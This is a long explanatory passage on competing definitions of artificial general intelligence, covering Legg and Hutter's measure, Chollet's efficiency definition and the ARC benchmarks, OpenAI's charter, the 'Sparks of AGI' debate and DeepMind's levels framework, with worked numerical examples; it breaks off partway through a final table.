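The length of a program depends on the computer it runs on or, in practice, on the programming language. A task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, a universal computer for which all the programs are written. Switching machines changes the length of any shortest program by no more than a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when programs are long. But an environment's weight halves with every bit added to its shortest program, so even a small change in length can reverse the ranking of two agents.

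In the toy case, shuffling the three K values among A, B and C never puts the specialist ahead, because the generalist gets 0.525 in any order and the specialist gets at most 0.5. The ranking changes on another machine where B and C each need one more bit. The K values are then 1, 3 and 4, and the weights are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.0625. The generalist's total falls to 0.4125 and the specialist's remains 0.5, so the specialist wins even though both agents behave as before.

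Legg and Hutter knew that an agent's score depends on the choice of reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines compared were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They describe an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward forever. A rigged reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Any agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

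Using similar constructions, Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. On other machines, even AIXI scores close to zero. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

These machines are contrived, and an obvious remedy is to allow only natural ones. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with little overhead, but the choice of standard machine would then be arbitrary. They also report that a mathematical attempt to identify the most natural machines failed. So the formula can't rank agents until somebody picks a machine. The proofs don't settle whether reasonable machines would rank capable agents very differently.

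The weights have drawn other criticisms. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. An agent could therefore do badly in nearly every environment and still score well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

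No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it to that of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. In practice, people run a batch of statistical tests. If those tests were the definition, a sequence built to pass them would count as random even if it followed a pattern. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to have a clean definition and improve the tests over time.

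Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) developed a test that approximates the score. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) had already proposed a more thorough redesign, which replaces K with a computable measure of complexity. Its test includes only environments that distinguish good agents from bad ones, respond immediately to actions and are balanced enough for their scores to be averaged. The difficulty adjusts to the agent's level, and complex environments receive more weight than in Legg and Hutter's formula. Testers can stop at any time and still get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

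This makes the idea practical but does not remove the arbitrary choice. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that their test measures general intelligence if the machines that generate the environments are "unbiased", but Leike and Hutter could not find an unbiased machine.

Another complaint is that the formula ignores the resources an agent needs to succeed. It does take some account of experience, because rewards in each environment are limited and an agent that learns slowly during the test tends to miss some of them. But it doesn't penalize an agent for what it was given or learned before the test, such as rules that programmers wrote in or years of simulated practice. It also doesn't penalize an agent for using enormous amounts of computing power. Legg and Hutter defend this by imagining a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. They argue that nobody would call the rat *more*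 intelligent because its brain is smaller. They would still give a high score to an agent that succeeded everywhere by using an absurdly large table of ready-made answers.

### Buying skill

François Chollet's main concern is the knowledge and training a system brings to the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), written while he was at Google, he argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a known task, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying vast amounts of training data.

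He illustrates the second method with a program that barely learns. It stores game situations, each paired with a good move, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited data, it could play any video game well. More data would improve its play but not its ability to handle situations unlike those it had stored.

OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, is his real example. It had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice and beat top human players. Yet within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

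Intelligence tests made for people have the same weakness. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a 2003 experiment in which Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well as a person on IQ tests. Chollet argues that the programs did well because their developers had solved the problems themselves and put the solutions into code. He writes that the resulting program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a mathematical proof.

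This gives Chollet an answer to complaints about the AI effect. Because people must use general ability to learn chess, skill at the game is good evidence of that ability in a person, but not in a machine that acquired the skill another way. He concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new ones.

Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if somebody wants a machine only to play chess.

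### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet reads Legg and Hutter's definition as combining skill ("achieve goals") with adaptability ("a wide range of environments"). His own definition focuses on adaptability and describes intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

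Leaving out some averaging over the different courses that training could take, his formula for one task is:

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

A system's intelligence is the average of this over all the tasks in some chosen range. Value is how much the tester cares about the task, and skill is the level the system has reached. The other three terms are shares of the shortest program that does the task well enough, and like K they come from lengths of programs:

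- **Prior knowledge** is the share of that program already contained in the system before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that training supplies and that is still new to the system. If a fast learner has absorbed everything after ten lessons, the next ninety don't count against it. They do count against a slow learner who needs all hundred.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share that is still missing from both the starting system and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. It is zero if the task holds no surprises.

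Suppose three systems reach the same skill at one task, with skill and value both equal to 1. (The figures are invented.)

| System | Generalization difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5 |
| System programmed with most of the answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 1.0 = 0.1 |

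A measure of skill alone would rate the systems equal. The programmed system scores lowest because its built-in knowledge counts twice, increasing the denominator and leaving the system little to work out. A program that contained the whole answer from the start would score zero.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about Occam's razor. Suppose a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules is that anything above zero is true. The next point is −0.1, and its label is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that being prepared for surprises takes extra information, which the shortest program discards. But one example can't establish that longer programs usually do better, and the short rule would have been the correct one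 here if the last label had been "false".

His formula has some of the same problems as Legg and Hutter's. Nobody can calculate it exactly because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, and those lengths vary with the choice of machine. The tester must also decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. Chollet openly chooses the range of tasks that people can do. He presents his formula as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, is favorable to the definition but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning.

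### From no generalization to extreme generalization

Chollet defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and he divides it into grades. A tic-tac-toe program that checks every possible game has none, because no position is new to it. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs and can sort new photographs of them shows local generalization, which means handling new examples of a familiar task. Broad generalization means handling a whole category of activity, including situations that the developers didn't foresee. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. In 2019, he thought that even the most advanced systems arguably fell short of this.

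Chollet defines extreme generalization as the ability to take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. The only examples he knew were humans and possibly some other animals. He uses "generality" to mean extreme generalization over the range of tasks that belong to human life. On this account, a system can have more or less general intelligence.

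He also makes these grades stricter by requiring that a fair test of generalization use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. A developer who knows a task may have built in exactly the knowledge it calls for, even if the task is new to the system.

### How an ARC puzzle works

To apply these ideas, Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 visual puzzles. He published 800 of them and kept 200 private so that developers could not prepare for those. This version later became known as ARC-AGI-1.

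Each puzzle has an average of about three demonstrations, each a pair of grids, an input and an output, made up of squares in up to ten colors. The solver has to find the rule that turns every input into its output, then apply it to a new input. In one puzzle, the solver has to extend a diagonal line across the grid, making it rebound when it touches a red obstacle. In another, the answer is the shape that appears most often in the grid.

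The solver draws the answer from scratch, starting with the size of the grid, and has three attempts. An attempt succeeds only if every square is right. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved.

Chollet designed the puzzles this way to try to control each term in the formula. The handful of demonstrations limits experience. Each puzzle has a different rule, which is supposed to keep generalization difficulty high, and Chollet made most of the puzzles by hand because developers could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. The puzzles should require only the prior knowledge that psychologists think people have from birth or soon after: an understanding that things hold together as objects and that some objects pursue goals, and a grasp of small numbers and basic geometry. They contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. Three people with high IQs worked on the puzzles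 separately, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them.

Chollet listed the test's weaknesses himself. He had not measured how much generalization the puzzles required. Nobody had shown that a high score predicted success at anything else, and a set of only 1,000 puzzles might be solvable through shortcuts. He called his hopes for what a solution would mean "highly speculative" and compared them with the earlier hopes for chess.

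The definition is about how efficiently a system learns, but an ARC score is just a success rate. The score is evidence of efficient learning only if the solver hasn't already had a lot of relevant practice, and the rules of the puzzle can't ensure that.

### Results on the first two versions

The first public contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The best entries mostly used program search, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). Chollet had sketched this method in his paper. The developer writes a small language of grid operations, such as rotating a shape or filling an area, and the computer tries combinations until it finds some that turn every demonstration input into the right output. The winning score was about 20%, and progress over the next few years was slow. By 2024 the best contest entry had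 reached 53.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) presented a harder set of puzzles, with a million dollars in prizes, including a main prize of $700,000 for the first team to solve at least 85% of the private puzzles. Entrants' programs had twelve hours on four graphics chips to attempt 240 unseen puzzles. They had no internet access, so they could not use a large commercial model. The best entry that year scored 24%, so nobody won the main prize.

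The big developers competed separately. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all worked with ARC Prize in 2025 to verify their systems' scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, put the leading models near human level on the first version but far below it on the second.

The drop suggests that part of the models' success was specific to the first version, because a harder set of the same kind of puzzle shouldn't have lowered their scores so much if they had acquired the general ability Chollet had in mind. But people's performance also varies with the difficulty of the puzzles, so a lower score on a harder test doesn't prove this. The survey's figures on efficiency are more informative, given Chollet's definition. Systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

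*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also questions high scores, because a benchmark that ties intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may just measure aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet had said in 2019 that only studies comparing ARC scores with performance elsewhere could settle this. He had also suggested a better format, in which solvers experiment and are scored on how much feedback they need. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that GPT-6 Astra nearly completed in September 2026, moved in that direction by counting the player's moves.

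### What each definition leaves out of account

Both definitions are functional, and Deep Blue scores very low under both. Neither includes computing power in its basic formula, though Chollet says a tester could add it.

The two definitions differ on whether it matters how a system got its skills. Suppose two programs will behave identically in every situation from now on, but one learned its skills from a few examples and the other had them written in by its developers. Legg and Hutter's formula must give both programs the same score, since it depends only on what an agent does. Chollet's can give them very different scores, because it takes into account how much information went into producing the skill. An employer choosing between the programs for tasks they can already do would have no reason to care how they got their skills, but someone who wanted to know how either had coped with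 novelty so far would need that information.

Chollet's definition is therefore harder to apply to a finished product. A tester who can only watch a system work can't tell how much of the answer its developers supplied. The tester needs either a full record of what they supplied or new tasks they couldn't have anticipated, which ARC's private puzzles are meant to be. Both are harder to get when the system was trained on a large part of the public web.

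## 2018 to 2023: Economic value, and language models that did many tasks

OpenAI published its definition of AGI in a charter in April 2018, about a year and a half before Chollet's paper. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summed up the goal as making machines smarter than people, but the definition is about work and does not mention learning or understanding. An assessor could therefore apply it without knowing how a system learned its skills.

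OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Someone would have to decide what counts as success, and nearly every word of OpenAI's definition of AGI leaves room for argument.

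### The charter's definition, word by word

The charter contains no measure of autonomy. Suppose a program drafts contracts better than most lawyers, but only when a lawyer asks, and a lawyer then checks each draft. The program does valuable work, yet few people would call it highly autonomous. The charter also refers to "systems" in the plural, and no clause requires a single system to do all the work. Under a literal reading, which OpenAI presumably didn't intend, a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, would together count as AGI, although none of them could do a second job.

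"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost, and "humans" could mean average adults, average workers in an occupation or the best workers in it. Morris and colleagues match the charter's threshold to a level they call "exceptional", at which a system equals or beats 99% of skilled adults on most tasks. Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, used a much lower threshold in December 2024, when he wrote that the company had already achieved AGI because its models were "better than most humans at most tasks". The NESS's *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) found the claim somewhat reasonable under that definition. But most humans have never drafted a contract or read an X-ray, so a system can do both better than most humans and still be worse than any competent lawyer or radiologist.

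"Most" depends on what the assessor counts. Suppose an economy has 60 cleaners and care workers, who earn $30,000 each, and 40 office workers, who earn $80,000 each. A system that outperforms people at all of the office work and none of the rest covers 40% of the jobs but 64% of the wages, so it is AGI if "most" refers to pay but not if it refers to jobs. The work being counted also changes over time. When machines do some kind of work cheaply, its price tends to fall, and people move into work that machines can't do. An assessor who always used the current economy could keep finding that machines fell short, even after they had taken over most of the work that people did in 2018.

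It matters even more whether "work" includes physical work. Building, nursing and harvesting are economically valuable, so read literally, the definition requires an AGI to have a robot body. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

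The phrase "economically valuable" leaves out some uses of intelligence. A parent looking after a child at home earns nothing for much the same work that a nursery worker is paid to do. Morris and colleagues give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples of abilities without a clear price. These abilities may earn money indirectly, through film sales or the success of a perceptive chief executive, but it is unclear whether prices capture everything people mean by intelligence.

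Morris and colleagues also think that a definition based on economic value requires a system to be deployed, because it produces no value until someone uses it. Law, ethics or public opinion could keep a capable system out of use, so Morris and colleagues would ask only whether it *could* do the work. This objection is stronger against people who measure AGI by jobs lost than against OpenAI's charter, because a trial could show that a system outperforms doctors at diagnosis even in a country that bans it from hospitals. OpenAI also did not treat economic upheaval as proof of AGI, since it wrote in the charter that it expected AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI".

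The definition has the advantages of a functional one, since it ignores mechanisms and money offers a possible measure. But OpenAI hasn't kept to one wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops both autonomy and work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. In 2026 he published new principles for the company that put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). That September, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggered anything in the contract with Microsoft, Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

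### One training task, many uses

Most AI programs of the 20th century were easy to classify because they did only the task their developers had built them for. Large language models are harder to classify because they can do many tasks, although their basic training consists of just one, predicting the next word of a text. Judged by that task alone, a language model is as narrow as a chess engine. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text so far and predicting again.

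Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Guessing the word after "The Danube flows into the Black" takes some geography, and guessing the word after "seven plus five is" takes arithmetic. People write about almost everything they do, so a model that improves at predicting their writing picks up something about most subjects. In early 2022, the psychologist Taylor Webb gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, abstract problems like those in IQ tests, and it solved many of them. Webb told Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren’t people*, that the result upended everything he would have predicted.

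Users could also set new tasks in ordinary sentences. In few-shot learning, the user shows the model a few examples of a task and then gives it a new case. In zero-shot learning, the user only describes the task. In their October 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig illustrate this with "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A reader who has never seen the word can come up with "give" and "take", and a language model can attempt the task from the same one-line description. Nobody has to write code or collect training data for it, whereas a person had to prepare every new puzzle by hand for the General Problem Solver.

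Such a system did not fit clearly into the old division between narrow and general AI. The way developers trained the model fits the ISO/IEC standard's phrase for narrow AI, "focused on defined tasks", but people used it for "a broad range of tasks", the standard's phrase for general AI.

### "Sparks" of AGI

Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had early access to GPT-4. In March 2023, a team of fourteen led by Sébastien Bubeck, a machine-learning researcher at the company, published the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described GPT-4 as an early, still incomplete version of an AGI.

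Bubeck and colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, according to Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Can ChatGPT Reason?*. The statement defined intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could do all of these except plan. If the list is a set of requirements, that one failure makes the system incomplete. Learning from experience was also doubtful, because GPT-4 had no long-term memory.

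The team gave up on standard benchmarks. Bubeck explained in an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023) that he didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, which might have included the tests. The makers of BIG-Bench, a collection of about 200 tasks, had put a secret code in their files so that anyone could check whether a model had been trained on them. GPT-4 could reproduce the code, which suggested that it had. Exams for people also fell short because they don't test abilities that people are assumed to have. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers, and on the Amazon questions it outscored every human user of the practice website, but the interviews didn't test whether it could remember one day's work the next day.

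Microsoft researchers invented odd requests for GPT-4 that nobody was likely to have answered online. They asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a letter in which Gandhi supports an electron's campaign for US president. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and putting the laptop on top, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

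Bubeck was most impressed by GPT-4's work on a drawing of a unicorn. He asked it to draw one in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical documents from written instructions for lines and shapes. The result was crude but recognizable. The team then altered the code heavily, deleted the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back. According to Eisenstein's *A test of artificial intelligence*, the model had to find the code that drew the head and work out where a horn would go. It succeeded, and Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence" of reasoning. He was confident that nobody had posted a unicorn in TikZ, and said that further experiments had confirmed it, but he couldn't search the training data.

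GPT-4 also failed in ways that a capable adult would not. It couldn't solve a Sudoku, and its short tunes had no clear harmony. Bubeck's favorite failure starts with a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588. The task is to change one digit so that the total changes by a specified amount, for instance to 595. A person might try the digits in turn and find that the 3 must become a 4. GPT-4 would name a digit more or less at random before doing the arithmetic. Its wrong answer then became part of the text it was continuing, and it produced justifications for the mistake.

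OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-4's scores and mistakes don't show what current models can do. Bubeck said that a system would remove all ambiguity if it proved theorems that people could not, and he imagined a future model proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

### What critics said about the tests

Researchers disagreed sharply about the paper. Alex Petrov thought it was pivotal, but wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Clippers 10/3*, that many others considered it a disgrace to the profession. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told WIRED that the paper had interesting phenomena followed by "really over-the-top claims" (*Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, 2023).

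Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University complained that companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. He pointed out that Bubeck and colleagues had described their approach as subjective and informal. Mitchell objected that nobody could repeat the experiments, because it was unclear exactly which version of GPT-4 the team had used or how OpenAI had trained it. Outsiders had access only to a later version, which Microsoft said was less powerful.

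The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained mainly about the secrecy. In *The Sparks of AGI?*, he argued that scientists couldn't test a claim about reasoning and creativity without access to the training data. His colleague Ernie Davis had told him that OpenAI was also adding users' experiments to that data, so a researcher who invented a puzzle and tried it on the model might be teaching it the puzzle. Marcus also asked whether a calculator could count as an early, incomplete AGI. Bubeck and colleagues could answer that a calculator has almost nothing on the psychologists' list and GPT-4 has most of it, but the question is fair because they set no minimum.

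Because GPT-4's training data was secret, nobody could tell whether the model had worked out an answer or adapted one it had seen. This weakened the claim that it could reason much more than the claim that it was broad. Even if GPT-4 had recalled half of its answers, one program had still handled proofs, drawings, letters and code on request, without being reprogrammed. The remaining dispute was whether that kind of breadth was enough for AGI.

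### "Already here"

Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford and formerly Google's director of research, thought that the language models of 2023 were already AGIs. They compared these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Later machines far surpassed ENIAC in speed, memory and reliability, but people still recognize it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it with loops and conditions, a flexibility its predecessors lacked. Similarly, they argued, ChatGPT would still be one of the first AGIs even if later AI improved on it enormously.

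Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe five ways in which the models were general. The models covered almost any topic that people had written about online, and did many kinds of task, from summarizing to customer support. Some handled images, sound or video as well as text. They conversed in dozens of languages, and they could take on a new task from a description or a few examples. This last ability matters most to the argument, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider a program narrow if its engineers chose all its tasks in advance, even if it was trained on fifty of them.

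"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" attributes the reluctance to speak of AGI to four causes. One is skepticism about tests, which the essay largely accepts. Developers often tune a model to the kind of question an exam uses, so passing the bar exam doesn't qualify a model to practice law. People also tend to mistake fluent language for intelligence.

Another cause is loyalty to rival theories, such as Marcus's view that a robust AI needs machinery for manipulating symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig sort such criticisms into two kinds. Some critics insist that an AGI must be built in a certain way, even if a system built differently passes every test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that passing should be enough, and that if it isn't, the test needs fixing. Other critics predict that a system built the wrong way will never pass, which a pass would refute. This is a clear defense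 of a functional definition, but it depends on a well-constructed test, and they had just admitted that better tests were needed.

The third cause is a wish to keep something special for humans, often by requiring consciousness. They answer that nobody can verify consciousness in a machine, and that knowing whether it is conscious wouldn't change how well it does any task. The fourth is fear of the economic consequences. They think people should openly debate who benefits and who is harmed, but shouldn't let the answer decide whether AGI exists. That is reasonable advice, but a critic's motives don't determine whether the critic is right. Someone with no fear of AI and no interest in consciousness could still find the models too unreliable to count as AGI.

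### Breadth without reliability

Morris and colleagues gave that reply a few weeks later. They agreed that generality is crucial but wanted to measure performance too, because a model that writes code and does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet general at a useful level. Their framework of levels includes both the charter's AGI and the essay's.

The two sides also disagreed about how well the models performed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the models were competent at nearly any information task that people can do, as long as it could be posed and answered in language and the result could be measured. Morris and colleagues defined competence more strictly, as matching the median skilled adult, and found it in only some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. They put the models closer to an unskilled person on most other tasks, including mathematics and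 anything that depended on factual accuracy.

Marcus and Davis (2023) were blunter in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, accusing the essay of lowering the bar. Marcus had earlier consulted Goertzel and Legg on a definition of AGI that requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. The models of the time couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers, which Marcus's nine-year-old did better, or follow the rules of chess, and they invented facts when asked for a biography. Those examples have dated, but reliability still matters because small error rates add up over a long job. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

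Marcus and Davis also made two weaker arguments. First, graphics chips were designed for video games but turned out to be useful for training AI, and the web outgrew its original purpose of sharing scientific papers. Neither is an AGI, so usefulness beyond the original purpose doesn't prove general intelligence. But people had to write new software for each new use of the chips and the web, while a language model can start on a new task from a description. Second, they argued that if language models were AGIs, everybody would use them for everything, whereas engineers still preferred other methods for robotics and planning. But people, the usual example of general intelligence, also use specialized tools such as calculators.

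### The argument restated in 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI released Astra, Agüera y Arcas defended the claim again in an interview with Musser. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he said. He treats how well a system performs as independent of how general it is, so he counts the early models as general even though they were clumsy. He suggests that training on a single task produced breadth because language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider capacity.

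Musser points out that people are a poor model for this, because brain damage can take away someone's ability to speak or understand words but leave their ability to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are cleanly separate in people but not in language models. Current models can also use other programs to make up for their weaknesses.

The restatement avoids the objection about reliability because it no longer depends on competence. But by that standard, a program that answered every question with a random sentence would cover an unlimited range of tasks, and nobody would call it general. Measuring breadth therefore requires a minimum level of performance, and the argument needs a reason for setting that minimum as low as the first language models' performance.

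Two pioneers of AGI research disagreed with Agüera y Arcas on other grounds. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power on simple questions. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn and reason better. This standard is close to Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. A system could not meet it by becoming broader or more reliable. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and he thought it lacked a creative spark.

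A week after Musser's article appeared, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues published the essay *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), which suggests that AGI "may arrive" through societies of AI agents that can do more together than any single model. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI arrived years ago, unless the essay uses the term in the stronger sense that Agüera y Arcas had complained about to Musser.

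## 2023 to 2024: Defining AGI by what a system can do

Any measure of breadth needs a minimum level of performance. In autumn 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed five named levels instead of a single minimum. They published the work in July 2024 as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

They started from nine existing formulations, including Turing's, Searle's, Gubrud's and OpenAI's, and drew six principles from them. A definition of AGI should:

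1. concern what a system can do, not the process by which it does it;
2. measure both generality and performance;
3. cover cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill, without requiring physical ones;
4. ask whether a system could do the tasks, not whether anyone has put it to work;
5. use tests that resemble real tasks people value;
6. describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

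Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. For example, Morris and colleagues want an AGI to know when to ask for help, which requires some awareness of its own limits. They consider learning essential because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use.

Excluding physical tasks is more disputed. Marcus had proposed five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols, and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which would need a robot. Morris and colleagues thought that physical ability makes a system more general but that a system can be an AGI without it. They liked attaching tests to a definition but doubted that passing these five would be enough.

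The fifth principle warns against choosing tests because they are easy to score. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman suggested a more realistic test, which was to give an AI $100,000 and ask it to make $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues approved of the long, complicated task but not of making profit the only goal, since a system might pursue profit in ways its makers never intended.

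### The table of levels

Engineers grade self-driving cars by how much of the driving they do, and the sixth principle applies the same idea to AGI. The resulting table has six levels of performance and two columns for generality. "General" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The examples in the table date from 2023, and their placement is approximate.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
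|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
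| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (superintelligence) |

Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, can handle almost any kind of task, but only because humans do the work. AlphaFold does only one task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, and does it better than the world's top scientists.

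Morris and colleagues called the fourth level "Virtuoso" in the original version, but later changed it to "Exceptional", a term from a 2025 DeepMind report that they thought described the level better. Some summaries by other people still use the old name, including *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which also proposes a finer scale of generality.

The names in the general column can mislead. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is closest to what most earlier definitions meant by AGI, but the level below it, "Emerging AGI", also has AGI in its name. People can therefore cite the table to argue either that ChatGPT was a kind of AGI in 2023 or that AGI had not arrived.

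In early 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* still placed the best models at "emerging". They could do coding tasks that take a person several hours, but he judged them worse than almost all people at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to redecorate a bathroom. He wrote this before GPT-6 Astra and the other models of late 2026.

A system's level can also depend on who is using it. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as expert because it draws better than most people, despite sometimes giving hands the wrong number of fingers. But most users don't know how to word a request to get its best work, so in practice it may be only competent. Two of the principles therefore conflict, since a test of potential should use the best possible request, while a test that resembles real use should take requests from ordinary users.

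DeepMind rates autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a person doing everything to an AI acting alone. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people don't have to grant it. Unlike OpenAI's charter, the DeepMind definition therefore doesn't require an AGI to be highly autonomous.

### An example with ten tasks

To be a Competent AGI, a system must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Suppose a tester chooses ten tasks, and a system scores at the 90th percentile on four and the 40th on the other six. It isn't a Competent AGI, because it reaches the 50th percentile on only four of the ten tasks.

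Its developers now raise its performance on two of the six weaker tasks to the 50th percentile. The system meets the standard on six of the ten tasks and becomes a Competent AGI, although its average percentile has risen only from 60 to 62. Its performance on the other four could fall from the 40th percentile to the 1st, and it would still be a Competent AGI.

The tester can also change the result without changing the system. In the original case, suppose the tester splits each of the four strong tasks in two, so that "writing" becomes "writing letters" and "writing reports". If the system is equally good at both halves, it passes eight tasks out of fourteen. Splitting the weak tasks instead would give it four out of sixteen.

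All this assumes that "most" means more than half. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be much higher, though they hesitate to set a rule such as 90%. A 90% threshold would change several of the results.

| Case | Tasks at or above the 50th percentile | More than half? | At least 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 4 of 10 | No | No |
| Two weak tasks improved | 6 of 10 | Yes | No |
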